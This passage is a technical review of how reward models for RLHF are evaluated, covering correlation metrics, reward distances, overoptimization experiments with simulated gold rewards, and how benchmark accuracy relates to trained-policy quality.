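If a gold reward is available, researchers can compare rewards directly instead of going through preference probabilities. The Pearson correlation is

correlation = covariance of reward and gold reward / (standard deviation of reward × standard deviation of gold reward).

The Pearson correlation with the gold rewards is 1 when a model's rewards equal the gold rewards multiplied by a positive constant, plus any constant. It is −1 when the multiplier is negative. Models 1 and 3 both get 1 because scale doesn't affect the correlation. Model 2 gets 0.89 because its rewards are spaced differently from the gold rewards, which accuracy doesn't measure. Model 4 gets 0.84.

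For small policy changes, the Pearson correlation has an exact meaning. When β is large, training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + advantage / β. The expected gold reward then rises by about the covariance divided by β, and the KL divergence is about the variance of the rewards divided by 2β². Combining the two gives

gain in gold reward ≈ √(2 × KL divergence) × standard deviation of gold reward × correlation.

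The correlation in this formula has to weight each answer by its probability under the starting policy. The formula explains why model 2 produces a slightly better policy than model 4 when the KL divergence is very small. At a KL divergence of 0.266, the approximation is too rough, and model 4 produces the better policy.

The correlation with the gold reward can be badly misleading if researchers pool answers to different prompts. Suppose the gold rewards are 10 and 9 for two answers to an easy prompt, and 1 and 0 for two answers to a hard one. A reward model gives 9 and 10 on the first prompt and 0 and 1 on the second. It ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but its correlation with the gold reward is 0.98 because it correctly scores the answers to the easy prompt higher. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't benefit from the model getting the difference between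 prompts right.

Subtracting each prompt's average before pooling solves the problem and keeps useful information about scale. In the earlier example, both prompts had gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model gave 2, 1 and 0 on the first prompt but 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the second. The correlation within each prompt is 1. The pooled correlation after subtracting the averages is 0.77, which reflects the loss from using the same β for both prompts. The within-prompt correlations are more relevant for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group.

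The correlation also depends on which answers are scored. Suppose three reasonable answers have gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a gibberish answer has −10. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.5, 1 and −10 puts the reasonable answers in reverse order, but its correlation with the gold reward is 0.99. If the policy never writes gibberish, this reward model will train it to prefer the worse answers.

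Rank correlations use only the order of the answers. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, this equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it gives no information beyond accuracy on the same pairs. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and it falls more when an answer is many places out of position. Both are 1 for model 2, because its spacing doesn't affect them. For model 4, Kendall's tau is 0.33 and Spearman's correlation is 0.5.

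Researchers can make an ordinal measure more demanding by choosing pairs with closer gold rewards. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, calculates Kendall's tau only for consecutive moments in a robot's attempt at a task. The gold rewards at those moments differ much less than those in the paper's ordinary accuracy test, so the pairs are harder to order. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the consecutive pairs are in the right order, but it doesn't show whether the margins are the right size.

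The accuracy of a gold reward also depends on its source. If it comes from another Bradley-Terry model, its spacing contains that model's distortions, and a reward model can get a high Pearson correlation by reproducing them. Rank correlation is unaffected by errors in the gold reward's spacing, but it discards all information about spacing.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Research on robots and games produced more general ways to compare rewards. In those settings, an agent takes many steps, and two reward functions can give different rewards at every step yet lead to the same best behaviour. One harmless change is potential shaping. It gives each state a value Φ and adds

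γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole sequence of steps, these additions largely cancel.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores such changes. It first converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes potential shaping, and then calculates

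Pearson distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2).

The distance ranges from 0, when the correlation is 1, to 1, when the correlation is −1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that changing the scale or adding a constant does not affect the distance.

*STARC* (2023) develops a broader family of distances. It also proves that two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and a redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged.

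When a policy writes one complete answer to each prompt and gets one reward, this result means that the only harmless changes to the rewards are adding a constant for each prompt and multiplying all rewards by one positive factor. Any other change, even one that alters the spacing but keeps every pair in the right order, reverses the order of at least two policies, as in the earlier comparison between always giving B and giving A and C half the time each. In this setting, EPIC's idea amounts to the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average reward, which has the same dependence on the choice of answers.

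*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a further weakness of EPIC in tasks with many steps. EPIC's conversion evaluates a learned reward function on inputs outside its training distribution, where its values can be inaccurate. Two reward functions might then appear very different even if they agree on everything the agent does. EPIC also tests equivalence across all possible policies, so the distance can be large because of differences between policies that training would never produce.

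### Pearson Distance Correlation

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, a paper mainly about training reward models on signs of preference strength, propose a measure that ignores the direction of each margin. The Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) is

PDC = correlation between |gold_i − gold_j| and |r_i − r_j|,

where i and j are two answers. It measures whether pairs with a large gold difference also have a large reward difference.

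In the running example, the absolute gold differences for A–B, B–C and A–C are 1, 1 and 2. Model 2's are 0.1, 1.9 and 2, which gives a PDC of 0.54. Model 4's are 2, 0.1 and 1.9, which gives a PDC of 0.46. These values count each pair once. Kaufmann and colleagues' definition draws the two answers independently, so it can draw the same answer twice, in which case both the gold and model differences are zero. With only three answers, this happens a third of the time and raises the PDCs to 0.78 and 0.74. With many answers, the two calculations give nearly the same PDC.

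| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Pearson distance | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| PDC (distinct pairs) | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Expected gold reward at a KL divergence of 0.266 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

Model 2 scores better than model 4 on every measure in both tables, but at this KL divergence model 4 leads to the better policy. Reversing the order of B and C lowers model 4's scores, but it harms the policy less than model 2's small margin between A and B does.

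Kaufmann and colleagues made PDC independent of ordinal accuracy so that the two measures would complement each other. Calibration error depends both on whether the model picks the right answer and on how well it estimates the strength of the preference, so a developer can't tell from a lower error which of the two has improved. PDC's baseline is fixed at 0 when the sizes of the predicted differences are unrelated to the true ones, even if the model picks the right answer every time. PDC also ignores scale, which the researchers justify by noting that multiplying all utilities by a positive factor doesn't change which policy has the highest expected utility.

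They tested these properties on 1,000 items with random true utilities. Starting from perfect predictions, they reversed the direction of some predicted differences and shuffled the sizes of others among the pairs. PDC stayed at 1 when they changed only directions, and fell to about 0 when they shuffled all the sizes. Either change increased calibration error. Doubling the utilities and adding 5 left the PDC results nearly identical but altered the pattern for calibration error.

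This independence means that a high PDC is not enough to make a reward model useful. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reverse every pair but have a PDC of 1. A model that reversed the order on half of its prompts and got the rest exactly right would also have a PDC of 1, but its accuracy would be 50% if each prompt had the same number of pairs.

For answers to the same prompt, the order of the rewards and the distances between them are less independent than the test by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests. The test reversed pairs one at a time, but a reward model gives each answer a single reward that is used in every comparison. If the distances between all the rewards are exactly right, the order must be either completely right or completely reversed. A model that misranks only some pairs must therefore also have some distances wrong.

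PDC requires true utilities, which real preference data don't contain. As a substitute, Kaufmann and colleagues propose fitting a Bradley-Terry model to an entire large dataset and using its rewards to judge models trained on smaller parts. This tests how efficiently a method recovers the margins that the full dataset implies, but not whether those margins are right, because annotator noise, the choice of pairs and training length affect the reference model as they do any other Bradley-Terry model.

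### Fixed answers and the policy's own answers

All these measures depend on the answers in the test set, and training changes which answers the policy writes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured calibration during training. The researchers calibrated two rewards from language-model judges on answers written by four other models, then used each reward to train Qwen3-1.7B. They checked the 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the judges never saw.

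The paper's proposed reward stayed calibrated on these new answers, and its probabilities followed the true accuracy about twice as closely as those of the comparison judge. Its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the researchers found no sign of reward hacking. But the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. In some groups of sampled answers, both rewards gave the policy almost no usable signal, which better calibration couldn't fix.

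A reward model's agreement with a gold reward doesn't always last as optimization increases. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on prompts from a different distribution than the models' training data. They used each model in PPO training and in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, and scored the results with a larger gold reward model. With the reward model GRM, the gold reward rose during PPO training but fell in best-of-N sampling as N increased. With ODIN, it fell during PPO training but rose slightly in best-of-N sampling. For either model, a single score on fixed answers would have mispredicted the result of one of the two methods.

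## Training experiments with a simulated gold reward

To find out which measures of a reward model predict the quality of the trained policy, researchers have to train policies with different reward models and grade the results. Each run needs many judgements at several stages, which would be slow and expensive to collect from people, so most experiments use a strong reward model instead. Its output is called the gold reward. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a second reward model, called the proxy. The policy trains on the proxy's rewards alone, and the gold model grades its answers. Researchers can then separate real improvement from gains that appear only in the proxy reward.

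### The original design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They used the proxies in PPO training and in best-of-N sampling.

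With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy's reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the gain in gold reward, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

PPO: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how quickly further optimisation undoes the gain. In the formula for best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it held.

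They also tested whether two proxies with the same log-loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. They found only weak evidence for this. The test used best-of-1,000 sampling, which depends only on the order of the answers, so it couldn't have shown any advantage log-loss gets from its sensitivity to margins.

The labels in this design always favour the answer with the higher gold reward, so they contain no direct information about how much better that answer is. Gao and colleagues recognised that this leaves the proxies miscalibrated. After the experiments, they multiplied each proxy's rewards by the factor that minimised its log-loss on labels that included the gold model's confidence. This corrects the overall scale of the rewards but leaves the relative sizes of the differences between them unchanged. The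 proxies had only indirect evidence from which to learn accurate margins, so the original design is a poor test of whether such margins help.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has since repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. One version used labels without errors, and another drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In both, the gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

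√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Taken literally, this means that going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The paper used best-of-N sampling and direct reweighting of sampled answers, so it provides no evidence about how margins affect the speed of policy-gradient training.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

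In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting to test how differences in reward model accuracy affect policy performance. They found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and performance, and policies optimised against similarly accurate reward models could perform quite differently. How well accuracy predicted the final policy's performance also depended heavily on how they measured accuracy.

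They relate the gap to regressional Goodhart, the effect of selecting answers by a noisy score. An answer with a very high proxy reward is likely to be good, but it's also likely to have benefited from an error in its favour. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the gold reward is also normally distributed, the share of any rise in proxy reward that is real is

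variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

With equal variances, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. In this model, the gold reward can never fall as the proxy reward rises, so the falls in the experiments must have some other cause, such as noise with a different distribution.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how much its noise lowers the gold reward of the answers it selects. Suppose, as an invented example, that gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One reward model adds normal noise with the same standard deviation to every answer, which gives it an accuracy of 75%. Another reproduces the gold reward exactly on 99% of answers but adds 10 to a random 1%, and its accuracy is 99%. In best-of-500 sampling, the expected gold reward is about 2.1 with the first model and 1.1 with the second, because a batch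 of 500 almost always contains a few inflated answers and the second model selects one of them. Errors this extreme may be rare in practice, since Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 strongly predict best-of-N performance.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that its best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones, as scored by independent, highly accurate judge models chosen for each task. It uses trends in KL divergence to argue that moderate accuracy made training more balanced and stable. But reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in scale and spacing as well, so the result doesn't show which property made the moderately accurate models better to train on.

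### A direct test of reward variance

Razin and colleagues compared accuracy with reward variance in an experiment. Their gold reward came from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and their policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first trained to follow instructions. They took prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, using 33,135 examples to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy.

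The five Bradley-Terry reward models differed in the share of training prompts for which both answers came from the starting policy (on-policy answers): 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. For the remaining prompts, the answers were UltraFeedback's own (off-policy answers). The gold reward supplied all the preference labels.

A sixth, "compressed" reward model multiplies the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts. It still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but its margins on those prompts are close to zero.

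To put the models on a common scale, the researchers sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and standardized each model's 5,000 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the next table is roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help training.

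| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, drawing two answers per prompt, so each answer's advantage was its reward margin over the other. They ran each experiment three times and measured progress after one epoch, which in their software covers half of the prompts. The next table shows how each measure correlates with the increase in reward across the six proxies.

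| Measure | Correlation with increase in gold reward | Correlation with increase in training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.982 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | −0.762 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.933 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.676 |

The accuracy in the last row is the average of on-policy and off-policy accuracy.

Part of the 0.982 correlation would appear even if variance had no effect on learning, because when two reward models produce exactly the same change in the policy, the one with larger margins still shows a larger increase in its own reward. The correlation with the gold reward doesn't have this problem.

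For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. When training continued long enough, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that more accurate rewards typically took the policy to a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from its starting point.

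### How much depends on the compressed model

Six reward models are very few for a correlation, and Razin and colleagues built one of them, the compressed model, specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low reward variance. Among the five ordinary models, on-policy accuracy and reward variance fall together, with a correlation of 0.999, so one predicts almost any outcome as well as the other does. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy therefore depends on the compressed model.

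We can check this from the published figures. The paper reports rank correlations for several measures, and only one ordering of the six models fits them all. After one epoch, the 50% on-policy model had raised the gold reward most, followed by the 75%, 100% and 25% models, the compressed model and the 0% model. We can therefore remove the compressed model and recalculate the rank correlations for the other five. The same method works for the paper's four repeats, which all use the smaller policy Pythia-1B.

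| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pythia-1B, initially trained on UltraFeedback | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

On-policy accuracy predicts the increase in gold reward at least as well as variance in every setting. This is weak evidence, because five models in random order would give a rank correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six. In the third setting, the five variances are also all between 0.685 and 0.755, which is too narrow a range for variance to predict much. Even so, these experiments don't show that variance is a better predictor than on-policy accuracy for reward models trained in the usual way.

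Variance was also a weaker predictor in the repeats with all six models. Its ordinary correlation with the increase in gold reward fell from 0.834 to between 0.259 and 0.409. The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.286 to 0.892.

The compressed model confirms that a perfectly accurate reward can train a policy slowly. But on each prompt, its rewards are the gold rewards multiplied by a constant, so their relative spacing is correct. Training is slow because this constant is a thousand times smaller on half of the prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove nearly all of that difference. The experiment therefore tests the effect of uneven scale across prompts and provides no evidence about the effect of wrong spacing within a prompt.

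### High variance without accuracy

Razin and colleagues ran a second, more realistic experiment with four public reward models. They used six starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families and trained each for two epochs. The table shows the increase in gold reward and lists the reward models by RewardBench score, from 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B to 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
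|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training on it produced the largest increase in training reward each time. Yet it ranked last in gold reward for four policies and third for the other two. Its on-policy accuracy was between 64% and 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three models.

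On-policy accuracy was a better predictor of which reward model would lead to the best policy. The most accurate reward model led to the best policy in three cases, and in a fourth, the reward model that led to the best policy tied for the highest accuracy. The clearest exception is Pythia-2.8B, for which RM-Tulu-V2-8B was slightly more accurate than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B but raised the gold reward by 0.131, compared with 0.167 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

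The best reward model also changed with the starting policy, as the theory allows. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but no better than second for Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four results are within the variation between repeated runs.

The researchers repeated part of this experiment with GRPO, apparently again with two answers per prompt. With two answers, a larger margin doesn't produce a larger GRPO update. The reward from RM-Gemma-2B still increased the most for all three policies they tested. This supports the suspicion that the increase in training reward partly reflects the size of the reward model's margins.

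### Accuracy that ignores some harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by leaving out mistakes that are unlikely to affect training. Training generally lowers the probability of answers with below-average rewards, so if the preferred and rejected answers are both below the policy's average, their order often makes little difference. In the resulting measure, harm-aware accuracy, an item counts as correct if

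highest reward among the rejected answers < the larger of (reward of the preferred answer) and (policy's average reward).

Suppose the policy's average reward for a prompt is 1, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.3 and the rejected answer 0.6. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected answer got 1.4 instead, it would be a mistake under both measures.

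Calculating the policy's average requires some sampled answers, but this takes far less compute than a training run. The measure also uses some information about the size of rewards, because the average depends on their spacing. Changing the scale of the rewards or adding a constant for each prompt doesn't affect the measure.

Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. A reward model that scored every answer in the test set below the policy's average would get 100%, whatever order it put them in. This could happen when the test answers come from much weaker models than the policy.

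The researchers tested the measure with 13 reward models and four starting policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each combination three times with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the increase in gold reward, as well as the regret from choosing the highest-scoring reward model:

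regret = 100 × (best increase − increase with the chosen model) / best increase.

If the best reward model raised the gold reward by 0.30 and the chosen one by 0.24, the regret would be 20.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and a lower regret than ordinary accuracy. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, about 18% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy also did better when the researchers changed the prompts, the gold reward or the test set, which makes the improvement more credible. Still, neither measure is a dependable way to choose a reward model.

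Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test answers that the policy is likely to write. This didn't consistently help, so improbable test answers are probably not the main reason for the low correlations.

#### Partial credit

In a further experiment, Shang and colleagues used a program instead of a learned gold reward. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as to start the response with a verb, and the program checked whether the policy followed them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise.

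Both schemes give the highest reward to a fully correct response, but they differ in how they reward a half-correct one. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the policy initially followed the two instructions at similar rates, both schemes tended to work well.

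The result matches the theory that a fairly good answer can stall training, in a setting where the researchers could measure success exactly. It isn't a general argument against partial credit, because in some other cases with unequal starting rates, the policy learned both instructions quickly with it, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Accuracy on answers the policy doesn't write

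Off-policy accuracy was a poor guide to the increase in gold reward throughout the main experiment by Razin and colleagues. The reward model trained without any on-policy answers had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five ordinary models, at 76.2%, but led to the smallest increase in gold reward. The model trained only on on-policy answers had the lowest, at 63.0%, and led to a much larger increase, so a benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

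On-policy accuracy also becomes outdated, because training changes the answers the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data from the starting policy doesn't solve this. If the reward model isn't flexible enough to match the judges on every answer, its best fit depends on which answers are in the data. The best fit for the starting policy's answers then generally isn't the best fit for a later policy's, however many comparisons the developer collects.

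In a small illustrative task, each answer is a point on a plane. A simple reward model was accurate on points from the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from where it started. The true reward rose and then declined.

Their remedy retrains the reward model on the existing comparisons without collecting new labels. It weights each pair by

(current policy's probability of writing both answers) / (starting policy's probability of writing both answers).

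Pairs that resemble the current policy's answers therefore count for more. These ratios can vary greatly for long texts, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A ratio of one million then becomes a weight of about 1.01. They also combined the two policies' probabilities in the denominator to reduce this variation further.

The main test was summarisation, with a public 8-billion-parameter reward model providing the gold reward. Pythia-1B's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of retraining.

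Part of the improvement came from the KL penalty rather than the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so the penalty accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining four percentage points are consistent with a benefit from the reward model's better accuracy on the policy's current answers, but each method was run only once, which is weak evidence for a difference that small.

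### When one reward model judges another

A gold reward model's preferences are learned, and they may differ from people's. For example, if it overrates confident language, a proxy that learns the same bias will look accurate, and the gold reward will rise as the policy's language becomes more confident, even though people might not think the responses have improved.

Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the gold model with the language model GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and evaluation. The win rate again rose, from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with their full method. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when a GPT model compared the policies' answers. These checks make the findings less dependent on a single gold model, although language models may share biases that people don't have.

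The average increase in gold reward depends on how far apart the gold rewards are as well as their order, and a gold model trained on comparisons can distort these distances, as any other reward model can. A study of margins can therefore rank one proxy above another because of distortions in the gold reward. Win rates avoid this problem because they count only which answer the judge prefers, but they ignore how large each win is.

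## Benchmark scores compared with the policies that reward models produce

Human votes and tests with known answers can grade a policy without a gold reward model. Several research teams have trained policies with existing reward models, graded the policies in one of these ways, and looked for the benchmark score that best predicted the grades. Accuracy predicted the grades most strongly in a study that used human votes, but that study's training method ignored the size of reward differences.

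### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and tested it against trained policies. They chose nine reward models, mostly high scorers on RewardBench, and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes and converted them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model.

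They trained the policies with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers and needs no reward values. Its loss is

−log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the chosen answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer)),

where both changes are measured from the starting policy. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's favourite became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in the reward model's ranking, with the same draw for all nine models. Two reward models that ranked the 16 answers identically would therefore have produced the same training data, whatever their margins.

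The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy's 38-point lead means it would beat the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, though by less than the margin of error.

#### How accuracy compared with the other measures

Frick and colleagues scored the reward models on 16,038 earlier votes about answers from 20 chatbots. Accuracy was the share of votes, excluding ties, that a reward model predicted correctly. The other six measures concern whole chatbots instead of single answers. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots with the human ranking, and the row-wise Pearson correlation compares win rates between chatbots. Separability is the share of chatbot pairs that the reward model ranks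 with confidence, and confidence agreement measures how well those confident rankings match the human ranking. The Brier score penalises misplaced confidence about which chatbot is better.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the policies' ratings, with accuracy as the best predictor. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its results in its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. The correlations in the table differ slightly from the paper's because they are recalculated from the published overall scores, while the paper's main analysis correlates rankings.

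| Measure | Correlation with the policy's rating, all nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Separability | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Confidence agreement | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.06 | −0.52 |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.05 | −0.62 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | −0.06 | 0.51 |

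Accuracy is the best predictor in both columns, and it's the only one that still correlates in the expected direction without the Athene models. But its coefficient depends heavily on those two models, which had the highest accuracy and produced the two best policies. Several members of Frick's team had also helped develop Athene. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The team also calculated more than 70 coefficients from the same nine policies, so the highest ones are probably partly due to luck.

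Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B shows why the chatbot rankings were poor predictors. It had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models, at 56.6%, but the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.95. The benchmark has about 1,600 answers per chatbot, so mistakes about single answers largely cancel when the reward model ranks chatbots. They don't cancel in the same way when each mistake becomes a training pair, and this reward model produced one of the lowest-rated policies. LMArena's own summary, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking chatbots.

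This study is good evidence for preferring accuracy to measures that average across many answers, but not for preferring it to measures of reward margins. The study's Brier score concerns chatbots rather than the margin between two answers, and none of the correlations compares rewards with a gold reward. DPO never received the margins, so even a perfect measure of them could not have predicted anything here beyond what the ranking already determined.

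Another of the study's measures uses the spacing between rewards. For prompts with checkable answers, the team rescaled each reward model's rewards for a prompt to run from 0 to 1, then calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. They found that AUC predicted the ratings better than the other measures on these prompts. Averaged over the five sets of prompts, the recalculated correlations are 0.63 for AUC and 0.60 for accuracy. This small lead may be due to less random error, since AUC was calculated from all 32 answers to each prompt, while accuracy used only five pairs.

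#### Accuracy depends on the pairs

RewardBench accuracy correlated negatively with the same policies' ratings. This may be partly because Frick and colleagues selected reward models with high RewardBench scores, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain. RewardBench also tests different skills. A developer who chose among these nine reward models by RewardBench accuracy would have done worse than one who chose by accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes.

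Even on Chatbot Arena votes, a reward model can reach a respectable accuracy by favoring longer answers. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, whose choices closely follow length. It predicted 59.8% of all votes, a higher accuracy than three of the nine selected reward models, but only 6% of the votes in which the shorter answer won. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had a slightly lower accuracy, 59.1%, yet it led to the fourth-best policy. The team didn't train a policy with the baseline, so we don't know how such a policy would have been rated.

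### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak prediction for PPO

Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2 with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO training. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models, many of which they had trained themselves. For each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, they sampled 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers kept was 0.87.

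A correlation this high is plausible because RewardBench 2 and best-of-N are almost the same task. In both, a reward model has to put a good answer first, out of four in the benchmark and out of 16 in best-of-N. The part of the benchmark that takes spacing into account, the questions with several correct answers, had one of the lower correlations with best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the skills involved, which none of the seven tests measured directly. But best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so better spacing alone couldn't have improved the results.

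For PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT was trained with 17 reward models, and each policy's results were averaged over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce weaker policies. Among reward models suited to the policy, however, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similar results, close to the DPO model's.

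The model that each reward model started from mattered more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and policies trained with them often did not improve. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

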